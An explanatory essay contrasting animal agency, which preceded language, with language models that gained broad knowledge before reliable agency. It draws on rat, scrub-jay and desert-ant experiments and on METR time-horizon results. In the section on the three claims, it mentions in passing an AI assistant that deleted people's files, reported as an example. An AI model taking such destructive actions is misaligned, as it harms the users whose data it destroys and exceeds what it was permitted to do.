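# Agency before knowledge in animals, knowledge before agency in language models

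## What agency and knowledge mean, and how a language model gets each

Language models are computer programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. They acquired their abilities in roughly the opposite order from animals. A rat finds food every day without being able to name anything. GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in March 2023, could explain foraging as well as a very good biology student but could rarely complete practical tasks on websites. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) records the top mark in AP Biology, an American exam at first-year university level, and 87 points out of 150 in the semifinal of the USA Biology Olympiad, a score that only about one in a hundred human entrants could match. *WebArena* (2023) tested GPT-4 with 812 tasks on working websites built for the purpose, including a shop, a discussion forum and a platform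 for software projects. GPT-4 completed 14.41% of the tasks, and people completed 78.24%.

In animals, goal pursuit, memory and recovery from mistakes came hundreds of millions of years before language. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, observe that AI developers now build other kinds of learning on language, even in systems meant to control robots. They call this "exactly the reverse" of the order in human evolution and childhood. The difference matters for AI safety because several well-known arguments about dangerous AI infer from evolved minds how artificial ones will behave. Whether those arguments still hold depends on exactly which abilities come in a different order, and the everyday words "agency" and "knowledge" are too vague to identify them.

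### Agency in seven parts

Agency is the capacity to pursue goals over time by choosing actions, watching the results and adjusting. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, divide it into seven capacities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree. The two authors, a computer scientist and a philosopher at the University of Michigan, call the result an agential profile. A sponge larva has a low one. It has only the precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan, but it swims toward light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place on a reef to settle. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and switches itself on when dust builds up also has a low profile. Set against the seven capacities, a rat and a chatbot of about 2023 look roughly like this:

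| Capacity | What it consists of | Rat | Chatbot of about 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | Detecting and representing the surroundings, one's own state and the available behaviours | Detailed for places, objects and its own body | Very broad, but almost all from text |
| Goal-directedness | Having or acquiring goals and spending resources on them | Strong: food, water, safety, young | Thin: the goal is whatever the prompt asks for |
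| Expectation | Attaching expected values to the available behaviours | Good in familiar settings | Can describe likely outcomes in words |
| Decision-making | Selecting and starting behaviour on that basis | Constant | Selects words, starts nothing unprompted |
| Planning and self-monitoring | Forming and carrying out sequences of actions over time | Short routes and routines | Writes plausible plans, seldom completes one |
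| Learning | Revising expectations when outcomes differ from them | Lifelong | Lasts as long as the conversation |
| Autonomy | Exercising the other six without outside control | High | Very low |

Decades of brain recordings support the rat's column. Place cells, neurons in the hippocampus, fire when a foraging rat reaches a particular spot, and nearby neurons fire in a regular grid pattern that tracks the animal's position as it moves. Pezzulo and colleagues also describe "forward sweeps", bursts of activity that represent places ahead of the rat and that researchers have linked to route planning. In another experiment, rats learned to press a lever to start a tone of changing pitch and to let go when it reached a target frequency. This task requires a goal, an expectation and some monitoring of progress, but no language.

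In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) adapted tests that psychologists use on people and scored each of ten broad abilities out of ten. GPT-4 got 8 for general knowledge and 0 for storing new long-term memories. It also failed a planning test, which involved fitting a 14-day trip around direct flights and a meeting with a friend. It failed a test of adaptation too, in which the test-taker must infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback on each attempt. Planning and adaptation carry only one point each, so the evidence on them is slight. The planning test also requires only writing a plan, not carrying it out. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out movement and touch, where a rat would do best.

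Knowledge here means general information about the world that someone could state in language. A rat has no knowledge in that sense, though it has a great deal of practical know-how. Pezzulo and colleagues credit many animals with a "world model", an internal estimate of things the animal cannot directly observe, together with a way of predicting how those things will change if it acts. A rat's map of a maze is a world model, so this comparison contrasts know-how that an animal can use with information that a language model can state.

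Some philosophers object to treating agency as a matter of degree. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) argues for a threshold, because people treat an agent differently from a machine that only has some agent-like qualities. For example, the owner of a cat that likes to push things off tables stops leaving mugs there. In the paper's definition, an agent's actions and goals always depend on its surroundings, its repertoire of possible behaviour and its own accessible history, meaning what it has learned and achieved as an individual. A single-celled organism does not meet this definition, since its responses to light seem to depend entirely on what kind of organism it is. The language models of 2024 did not meet it either. Engineers use a looser test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adopts a technical standard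 that identifies an AI agent by perception, planning, memory and execution, and does not list learning from outcomes separately.

A threshold for agency is useful for deciding how far to trust a system, but it is poorly suited to showing whether agency or knowledge came first. Language models did not gain all the parts of agency at once, and a single yes or no would hide which came late. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil do identify the part that has lagged most, an individual history that shapes what the system does next.

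### Where a model's knowledge comes from

Developers build a language model in stages, and most of its knowledge comes from the first, pretraining. They feed the model text and train it to predict the next token, a word or fragment of a word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the strengths of its internal connections, to reduce the penalty. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on general-purpose AI, pretraining uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

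A language model learns facts because they lower its penalty for poor predictions. Suppose a textbook sentence states that the final electron acceptor in the electron transport chain is oxygen. A model that has learned some biochemistry will give "oxygen" a high probability and receive a small penalty, while one that has learned only grammar will spread the probability over thousands of nouns and receive a larger penalty. Given enough text, the model learns about history, law, arithmetic and the plots of novels in the same way. It also learns from recipes, repair manuals and accounts of how people got out of trouble, so a pretrained model has plenty of information about plans and goals.

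Pretraining lacks consequences, because the next sentence of the textbook is the same whatever the model predicted. Pezzulo and colleagues call such training passive because the learner is given data that someone else selected instead of gathering it by acting. Pretraining also gives the model no reason to start anything. Of the seven capacities, it supplies representation on a very large scale and a verbal form of expectation. For example, a pretrained model can state what usually happens if someone drops a glass bottle on concrete.

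### Where its agency comes from

Reinforcement learning, the main later stage of training, makes behaviour more likely when it earns a high reward. In one version, people judge the model's answers, and training favours the kind they prefer. This produces a limited form of goal-directedness, a strong tendency to do what the user requests. In another version, a program checks the result, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a piece of code works. The reward can depend on the end result alone, so training also reinforces behaviour that helps the model reach it, including splitting the problem into steps, comparing alternatives and going back after a mistake. This kind of training produced the "reasoning systems" that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits with recent gains on complex problems. It supplies much of the planning and self-monitoring that GPT-4 lacked, and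 it also improves decision-making when developers reward whole tasks involving many actions.

Reinforcement learning is closer than pretraining to how animals learn, because the model learns from outcomes. But the model's weights ordinarily stay fixed after training until the developer next updates them, while a rat keeps learning until it dies. The model lacks this ability to keep learning, which researchers call continual learning.

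A deployed model instead has a context window, which Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, defines as the maximum number of tokens the model can use in one call, counting both input and output. Anything in the window can affect the next word, so a user can correct a mistake or explain an unfamiliar rule and the model will usually take account of it. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compares the window to human working memory and warns that recall gets worse as it fills. This is partly because every token can relate to every other, which makes *n*² relationships for *n* tokens, or 100 million for a text of 10,000 tokens and 10 billion for one of 100,000. The window gives a model a record of its current situation and a temporary kind of learning, but both are lost when the conversation ends unless they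 are stored elsewhere.

The last component is ordinary software. Anthropic defines an agent as a language model using tools in a loop, and Bolin, an engineer at OpenAI, describes this loop in Codex, the company's coding agent. The software sends the model a prompt containing the user's request and a list of available tools. The model produces either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the software runs it, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. This can repeat hundreds of times before the model ends the loop with a final message. Codex resends the full history at each step because it keeps its requests "stateless". The model's weights do not change during the task, so everything the agent has learned in that time is stored in the prompt and in any files it has changed.

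When the prompt nears the limit of the context window, the software replaces it with a shorter version. Some agents also write notes to files outside the window. Anthropic describes a Claude model that kept tallies over thousands of steps while playing the video game Pokémon, read its notes after each context reset, and continued in-game training sequences that lasted several hours.

In the loop, a tool call changes a file or a web page, the result comes back, and the model can compare what happened with what should have happened. This lets the model act on decisions and plans instead of only describing them, and it lets the whole system run for a time without supervision. *WebOperator* (2025) brings together later results on the WebArena errands that show how much the surrounding software matters. Two agents both ran on GPT-4, but one completed 15.0% of the tasks and the other 35.5%. An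 agent using the later GPT-4o reached 53.0%. Extra general knowledge can explain little of the jump from 15.0% to 35.5%, since both agents used versions of the same model.

### Three claims about the reversed order

People who say language models developed backwards tend to conflate three claims about agency and knowledge: which came first, which is stronger, and which is the foundation for the other.

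The results of 2023 are good evidence for the claim about dates, which is that language models gained broad knowledge before they could act reliably. The claim does not hold for AI in general. AlphaZero, a program that Chai and Railton discuss, learned chess and Go at championship level by playing against itself, and it had no general knowledge. In humans, simple goal pursuit comes before language, but long-range planning comes well after it. Mumford (2026), in *AIs and Humans with Agency*, points out that five-year-olds, who already talk fluently, still cannot make plans out of sub-plans or allow for different outcomes midway, and that adult planning develops only in adolescence.

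Language models are better at knowledge than at action, but this can change. In 2023, GPT-4 scored in the top hundredth of entrants on a biology olympiad paper but had less than a fifth of the human success rate on web errands. A percentile and a success rate are different scales, but no reasonable conversion would close a gap that large. The gap was widest from about 2020 to 2025 and has narrowed since. GPT-5, released in 2025, passed the planning test that GPT-4 had failed in the battery by Hendrycks and colleagues, though it still scored zero for storing long-term memories. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, cites an estimate that the complexity of the software tasks agents can complete doubles about every seven months, but notes that simple errors can still derail them in longer projects. By late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a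 skilled person a day or more. Mumford's statement in May 2026 that language models had not made decisions affecting the real world was therefore already out of date, and his own examples include an assistant that deleted people's files. His view is better supported when it comes to bodies, since robots lag far behind agents that work on a computer and still handle a cluttered room worse than a toddler does.

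The boldest of the three claims, that intelligence can exist without underlying agency, does not follow from the other two. The text that models learn from was written by people who had cooked, traded, built and fought, so a model may have acquired the results of human agency without having to exercise any itself. Chai and Railton hold that in nature agency and intelligence had to evolve together, and someone could accept every date and score above and still agree with them.

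Three arguments about AI draw on this evolutionary history. The first is that sufficiently intelligent machines will strive to survive and dominate because evolved creatures do. The second is that AI will make a sudden leap in ability, as humans did after a long period in which the abilities of apes changed slowly. The third is that engineers will have to build minds from the bottom up because evolution built language and abstract thought on top of perception and action. Only this third argument directly contradicts the claim about foundations.

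## What animals could do before language existed

Fossils and genes help date when animals gained the abilities that make up agency, and experiments on living animals show which of those abilities don't require language.

### Six hundred million years as one calendar year

Behaviour rarely fossilises, so biologists date most early abilities indirectly. The oldest clear trails of crawling animals are about 560 million years old, and the nervous systems that controlled such movement are probably somewhat older. Learning leaves no fossils, so biologists look for abilities that distantly related living animals share, and infer that their last common ancestor probably had them too. Vertebrates, insects and molluscs can all learn by association, for example that a certain smell comes before food. Their lineages had separated by about 540 million years ago. Either their common ancestor could learn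 this way, or the ability evolved several times and may be more recent than that split.

The same reasoning gives a rough date for reward learning (learning which actions bring rewards) in vertebrates. Lampreys are jawless fish whose lineage split from that of most other vertebrates about 500 million years ago. They have basal ganglia, brain structures that help mammals select actions, and dopamine cells that connect to them. Early vertebrates therefore probably had the basic machinery for repeating actions that had brought a reward.

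If the last 600 million years were one calendar year, each day would cover about 1.6 million years and each hour about 68,000. The dates before the apes are approximate:

| Development | Years ago | Date in the calendar |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile animals with nervous systems | 560 to 600 million | January |
| Learning by association, if inherited from a common ancestor | At least 540 million | Early February |
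| Reward learning in vertebrates, on the same assumption | About 500 million | Early March |
| Early mammals | About 200 million | Start of September |
| Last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees | 5 to 6 million | 28 December |
| *Homo sapiens* as a distinct anatomical form | About 230,000 | 31 December, 8.40 pm |
| Latest date for the capacity for language | About 135,000 | 31 December, 10 pm |
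| Routine symbolic behaviour | About 100,000 | 31 December, 10.30 pm |

The last three dates come from Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues (2025), who used genetics to estimate a minimum age for language in *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population*. All human populations have full language. If the capacity for it had evolved after human populations first separated, some populations today would probably lack it or communicate in a fundamentally different way. The capacity should therefore be at least as old as the first separation, between the ancestors of the Khoisan peoples of southern Africa and those of everyone else. Miyagawa and colleagues used medians to combine 15 genetic studies of that separation, published between 2007 and 2023, and dated it to about 135,000 years ago, give or take 20,000.

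The studies disagree by more than that margin suggests. Their lower bounds are as recent as 53,000 years ago and their upper bounds as old as 210,000. The inference would also be weaker if a capacity that arose later could have spread between populations through interbreeding. It gives only the latest date by which the capacity for language could have arisen, not when people began to speak. By about 100,000 years ago people were routinely using pigments, wearing pierced shells and engraving patterns, which Miyagawa and colleagues take as a sign that language was already organising human life. Some archaeologists think these habits developed gradually instead.

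Other researchers favour older dates. *Dating the Origin of Language Using Phonemic Diversity* (2012) uses the variety of speech sounds to estimate that language is roughly as old as modern humans. That estimate is a minimum too, since a population crash that wiped out some sounds would make language look younger than it is. *On the antiquity of language* (2013) argues that Neandertals also had language. If so, language may go back to the ancestors they shared with modern humans, perhaps half a million years ago. On the calendar, that would move language from 10 pm to about 4.40 pm on 31 December, but the order of events would stay the same.

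### Goal pursuit: rats and a spoiled reward

A hungry rat that presses a lever for food may be pursuing a goal. A simpler explanation is that each pellet strengthened a direct link between seeing the lever and pressing it. The rat would then press whenever it saw the lever, regardless of what pressing produced, much as people flick a light switch during a power cut.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, found a way to tell the two explanations apart. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and also gave them another kind for free. They then taught the experimental group to dislike the food from the lever and the control group to dislike the free food. Finally, they let the rats press the lever again, but pressing no longer produced food. The rats that disliked the lever's food pressed less than the control group.

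In Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson's *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (2005), the reward was sucrose pellets, and the experimenters made rats dislike them by injecting lithium chloride, which causes illness. No food arrived in the final test, so the rats could not have learned there that pressing now produced something they disliked. If the lever had directly triggered the movement, they would have kept pressing, because the illness had nothing to do with the lever. Illness in general cannot explain the difference either, since the control rats had also learned an aversion, and a further test confirmed that it was about as strong. The best remaining explanation is that the rats remembered which food the lever produced and pressed according to how much they now wanted it.

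Researchers still use this test, often without making the animal ill. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), mice had 45 minutes to fill up on either the flavoured drink they had earned by pressing or a different flavour. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for. With longer practice, actions can become habits, which an animal performs without having the goal in memory, according to *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (2021). An animal can therefore pass the test early in training and fail it later.

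Rats are also limited in how they update their goals. Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to pull a chain and press a lever in sequence for a sugar solution. Some rats pulled first and others pressed first. The experimenters then made the rats ill after they drank the solution. The next day, the rats performed the action that came just before the reward less often, but performed the earlier one as often as before. In a second experiment, the earlier action declined only in rats that had tasted the solution again since the illness. A person who hears that a restaurant's oysters have poisoned customers can cancel a booking without tasting one, but a rat may need to taste the reward again before it gives up the first step toward it.

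### Memory: scrub jays and rotten worms

An animal can know where food usually is without remembering any particular occasion. Psychologists call memory of a particular event episodic memory, and it is hard to demonstrate in a creature that cannot describe the past. *Episodic memory in animals?* (2025) points out that an experimenter can train a rat to press one lever for water and another for food. Simple association accounts for the rat's knowledge of "what" and "where", but it is harder to show that an animal remembers "when" an event happened.

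In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson tested all three together in scrub jays, birds that hide food and come back for it later. The jays preferred wax worms to peanuts, but one group had learned from experience that worms rot and peanuts do not. In the long version of the test, these birds hid worms on one side of a sand-filled tray, hid peanuts on the other side 120 hours later, and came back 4 hours after that, when the worms would have been rotten. All of them searched the peanut side first. In the short version, they hid the peanuts first, so the worms were only 4 hours old when they came back, and 80% of the birds searched the worm side first.

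The birds could not have smelled or seen the food, because the experimenters had removed it and put in fresh sand. Clayton and Dickinson also tested whether jays forget worms faster than peanuts. They gave a second group the same delays but always replaced old worms with fresh ones, so these birds never learned that worms rot. The second group searched first on the worm side after both delays. *Time in mind* (2026) describes a later experiment that varied which food the jays hid first, which ruled out the possibility that the birds judged only how familiar each tray looked.

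A more lasting criticism was that the birds had only two places to look. A bird that avoids one has to search the other, whether or not it remembers what is there. *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays* (Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke, 2025) added two trays in which the birds had never been able to hide food. Eleven jays started, but only four completed both tests. After 4 hours, all four went first to the worm tray. After 76 hours, only one went first to the tray with the lasting food, which is what chance would predict with four trays. Counts of all searches leaned in the expected direction, but the difference was not statistically significant. The case for the jays' memory therefore depends much more on the original experiments than on this small replication.

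Clayton and Dickinson called the ability "episodic-like" because no test of behaviour can show whether a bird relives the event as a person does. Species more closely related to humans do not always perform better. In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) Fail a What-Where-When Task but Find Rewards* (2011), chimpanzees failed a similar task, though they found food by associating it with locations.

### Error recovery: desert ants that miss the nest

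The desert ant *Cataglyphis fortis* hunts for dead insects and similar prey on the salt pans of Tunisia, on trips that can exceed a kilometre. The heat and the even spread of food make scent trails of little use there. The ant finds its way back by path integration, keeping a running total of the distance and direction it has travelled. If each stretch of the walk is an arrow, the route home is the single arrow that cancels out all the others. The ant gets directions from the sky and distances from its own steps. Small errors add up, and the nest entrance is often just a tiny hole, so many ants arrive where the nest should be and do not find it.

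A lost ant searches for its nest systematically. It walks a loop back to where it began searching, then sets off in a new direction, and its loops gradually get larger. It therefore searches most thoroughly where the nest is most likely to be. But the ant might be responding to something near the nest, since *Context-dependent influence of path integration on nest plume following in desert ants* (2026) reports that returning ants also use visual cues and follow carbon dioxide that drifts from the entrance.

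Merkle, Knaden and Wehner (2006), in *Uncertainty about nest position influences systematic search strategies in desert ants*, removed those cues by moving the ants. They trained ants to visit a feeder 5, 10 or 20 metres south of the nest. They then caught each ant at the feeder, carried it about 100 metres to an unfamiliar area with no nest or obvious landmarks, and released it with a piece of food in its jaws. The ants still ran in the direction and for roughly the distance that would have taken them home from the feeder, and then began to search there.

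The experiment also tested whether every ant searches in the same way. Longer trips produced larger errors. The centre of the search was typically 2.0 metres from the correct position for ants from the nearest feeder and 4.3 metres for those from the farthest. Ants that had travelled farther also searched a wider area, which makes sense because they were likely to be farther off. Merkle and colleagues describe this as lower "confidence", but they also say that the ants surely cannot measure their own uncertainty. An ant could produce the same pattern without measuring it, by searching more widely after a longer trip.

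A very simple rule can produce most of the search pattern. In the model that Waldner and Merkle (2018), in *A simple mathematical model using centred loops and random perturbations*, built, a simulated ant takes steps of length *s*. The angle *γ* between its step and the line leading straight out from the starting point increases by a fixed amount each time, which bends the path into a loop. Its distance *r* from the starting point then changes by

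Δ*r* = *s*(cos *γ* − *b*|cos *γ*|)

where *b* controls how strongly the path returns. If *b* is 0.2, outward movement shrinks to 80% of what it would otherwise be and homeward movement grows to 120%. If *b* is zero, the simulated ant stays away from the starting point. With some random error added, the model produced paths much like nine that researchers had recorded in the field.

The ant recovers from failure without outside help, but it may not understand what went wrong. Its response to this one problem is built in, and evolution has had a very long time to refine it. A person who cannot find a car in a car park can search in a similar way, but can also ask an attendant or work out that the car has been towed.

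### Tomasello's four stages

These experiments use distantly related species, so on their own they do not form a history. The psychologist Michael Tomasello, in *The Evolution of Agency* (2022), proposes one. He treats agency as a kind of feedback control and argues that it developed in four stages among the ancestors of humans. The descriptions of what each stage added partly follow a review of the book, Econlib's *Cooperation Requires Large Brains*:

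| Stage | Ancestors | Living example | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed agency | Early vertebrates | Lizards | Pursuing a goal instead of only reacting |
| Intentional agency | Early mammals | Squirrels, cats | Switching between ways of reaching a goal |
| Rational agency | Early great apes | Chimpanzees | Working out why something happens and predicting what others will do |
| Shared agency | Early humans | Humans | Pursuing a goal jointly and keeping one another to it |

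A commentary on the book, emptywheel's *Goal-Directed Agency and Intentional Agency*, illustrates the start of the sequence by comparing a lizard with a nematode, a tiny worm. The nematode moves about, and food either enters its mouth or does not. A lizard eats insects that dart around unpredictably, so it has to leave its hiding place, go where insects are and pick out a particular one. Great apes go further than lizards, because if a method works on most blocks but fails on one, they may investigate what is different about that block.

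There is good reason to use living apes as a guide to human ancestors. *Evolutionary foundations of social identity* (2026) argues that when all the living great apes share an ability, they more likely inherited it than evolved it separately several times in a short period. Since they can all plan for future goals, draw causal and logical inferences and monitor their own uncertainty, their common ancestor with humans probably could too. According to *Human thinking, shared intentionality, and egocentric biases* (2015), Tomasello uses ape thinking as a model for human ancestors of 5 to 6 million years ago. Living lizards are a much weaker guide to early vertebrates, because their lineage has been evolving for as long as the human one.

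*Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* (2024) also disputes the starting point of Tomasello's scheme, objecting that there is no reason to begin with reptiles when many fish and some invertebrates behave in sophisticated ways too. The desert ants support this objection, since they pursue a distant target and adjust their search to the length of the journey. If insects belong in the sequence, goal pursuit either is older than the vertebrates or evolved more than once, and in both cases it is far older than language. Tomasello's scheme is most useful for its later stages, which distinguish the flexible but individual agency of apes from the human ability to share a goal.

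### Knowledge and planning without speech

Animal agency has always involved some knowledge. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston argue in *The evolution of brain architectures for predictive coding and Active Inference* that planning and imagination grew out of simple circuits for correcting errors. The simplest of these works like a thermostat. When body temperature rises above a set point, the circuit widens blood vessels to bring it down. A slightly more complex circuit also links sunrise with later heat, so it can start cooling the body before its temperature rises. That link is a small piece of knowledge about the world, which the animal has because it improves control.

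Other animals know much more. Rats can learn where food is in a maze as well as which way to turn. *Place vs. Response Learning* (2021) describes the first as using a cognitive map and the second as performing a learned movement. Adams and Dickinson's rats knew what their lever produced. Honeybees can learn to choose whatever matches a sample, and those that learn the rule with colours can apply it to patterns, which requires at least a simple concept of sameness. "Agency before knowledge" is therefore true of animals only if knowledge means the kind that can be stated in language.

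The word "agency" also needs qualifying, because most animals seem to plan only over short spans. Many animals do things that benefit them months later, such as storing food for winter, but an inherited tendency to hide food in autumn would produce the same behaviour without any thought of winter. Scrub jays again provide some of the best evidence for real foresight. Clayton, Bussey and Dickinson (2003), in *Can animals recall the past and plan for the future?*, concluded that the birds adjust what they hide to future needs. According to *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines* (2019), critics replied that the jays did not favour food that would become more desirable later. A further study found, in the words of its title, *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)* (2014). These birds apparently find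 it easier to remember how long ago something happened than to prepare for a particular future time.

Apes can plan for future goals, and human ancestors or their relatives were making stone tools in Kenya about 3 million years ago, so planning did not begin with language. But only humans have projects that last for years, involve many people and continue after the person who started them dies. These projects rely on agreements, instructions and a culture that accumulates over generations, all of which language makes far easier. Farming, which takes months of work before there is anything to eat, began roughly 12,000 years ago. Foragers no doubt planned across seasons long before that, but the agency needed to carry out a plan over years may have followed language in humans too.

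## Exam scores against task length, 2019 to 2026

Abilities are much easier to date in language models than in animals, because every model has a release date and researchers can give the same test to one model after another. Exams test what a model knows, and practical tasks of known length test how much it can do. GPT-4 came close to expert level on a broad exam in March 2023. Models took about three more years to reach an even chance of finishing a software task that takes an expert a full working day.

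### Knowledge exams

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law. Random guessing earns 25%, and its developers estimated that experts answering in their own fields would earn about 90%. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, got about 32% even after extra training on similar questions. GPT-3 got 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 got 86.4% in 2023. GPT-4's score left little room for improvement, so researchers wrote harder exams.

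One of the hardest exams is Humanity's Last Exam, which Phan and colleagues published in January 2025. Specialists across the sciences and humanities wrote its roughly 2,500 questions. The best model at the time scored 8%. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reports a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2.

Knowledge probably grew less in those two years than the scores suggest. Phan and colleagues had discarded questions that leading models could already answer, so the low scores at the start were partly due to how they built the exam. Claude Fable 5.2 also used tools, while the models of early 2025 did not. A model that can look things up and run calculations gets some of its marks through agency.

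### How METR measures task length

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures an AI agent's practical ability by its time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a stated probability. Task length is the time a human expert needs. METR was puzzled that models did very well on exams but could not reliably do the work of a remote assistant. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) suggests that agents struggle to string actions together more than they lack the skills or knowledge for single steps. One reason is that small errors add up over a long task.

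The version of the test that METR used in early 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take a person anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt each task, typically about four times in all, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks it has no usable times and relies on an expert's estimate. An AI agent then attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

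METR next fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success *p* to the human time *t*. The version that METR set out in March 2026 can be written as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* controls how fast success falls as tasks get longer. If *t* equals *h*, the fraction is one half. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any other success rate:

horizon at *p* = *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

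Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an illustrative *β* of 0.6. At 80% success, 1/*p* − 1 is 0.25, and 0.25 raised to the power 1/0.6 is about 0.1, so the 80% horizon is about a tenth of 12 hours, or 1.2 hours. If *β* were 1, success would fall more steeply around the 12-hour mark and the 80% horizon would be 3 hours. Real values can lie between these two. In *tdko's Shortform*, the forum user tdo (2025) posted METR's results for GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. These imply a *β* of about 0.8.

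Even an 80% success rate is too low for many practical purposes. With *h* at 12 hours and *β* at 0.6, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and the results would depend heavily on a few faulty ones. The 20-second figure therefore comes only from the curve, but it shows that a long 50% horizon is weak evidence of high reliability.

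METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that time horizons measure task difficulty, though people often misread them as the length of time an agent can run without supervision. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to the same paper. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a 50% horizon does not mean that each attempt has an even chance of success.

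The human times also come from skilled people who are new to the task. An employee who already knows the project would often be faster, and may finish a two-hour task in METR's collection in much less time.

METR counts only work that can't easily be split up, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks. A typical long task is like debugging a complicated program, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. This makes the time horizon a reasonable measure of agency over time, because the agent has to keep responding to the results of its own actions.

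### From two seconds to a working week

The table puts exam results next to 50% time horizons from about the same dates:

| Date | Knowledge exam | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2: about 32% on MMLU | GPT-2: 2 seconds |
| May 2020 | GPT-3: 43.9% on MMLU | GPT-3: 9 seconds |
| March 2023 | GPT-4: 86.4% on MMLU | GPT-4: 4 minutes |
| Early 2025 | Best model: 8% on Humanity's Last Exam | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: about 50 minutes |
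| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2: 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | GPT-6 Astra: about a working week |

The horizons for GPT-2 and GPT-3 are the least comparable with the rest. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, it re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, leaving out the oldest partly because they would have needed significant changes to the software that lets a model use tools. A task that takes a person two seconds also hardly involves pursuing a goal, so the first rows mostly show that these models could do almost nothing as agents.

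If a working week is 40 hours, the 50% horizon has doubled about 16 times since GPT-2, or once every six months on average. The pace has increased. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results on 20 November 2026, adding more open-ended work and tasks that take people far longer than the earlier ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and gives a doubling time of 3.6 months.

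Forecasters, even inside METR, have found this progress hard to predict. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works there, expected the longest 50% horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. A month later Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. Of 19 software tasks estimated to take more than 8 hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time, but only four reliably. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) then raised her guess to more than 100 hours. The November result of about a working week lies between her two forecasts.

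### How far to trust the horizons

The trend is much better established than any individual figure. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, none of which took a person more than 30 hours. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), METR had measured the human time for only five of the 31 tasks with estimated lengths of 8 hours or more. The longer tasks in the November update help with measurements above 16 hours, but their human times are harder to measure because finding several experts to spend a week on the same task is slow and expensive.

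Results near the upper limit also depend on a few tasks and on the shape of the fitted curve. When METR excluded publicly available tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as passed also lowered its 50% horizon, from 12 hours to 9, even though this could only improve the model's record. The model occasionally fails very easy tasks, which makes METR's fitted curve shallow, so the predicted success rate stays high for very long tasks. Without those failures the curve is steeper, which lowers the 50% horizon but almost doubles the 80% horizon, to over 2 hours.

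These problems mostly affect the height of the curve and have little effect on its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger experts, their times would make those tasks look too short, which could also change the doubling time.

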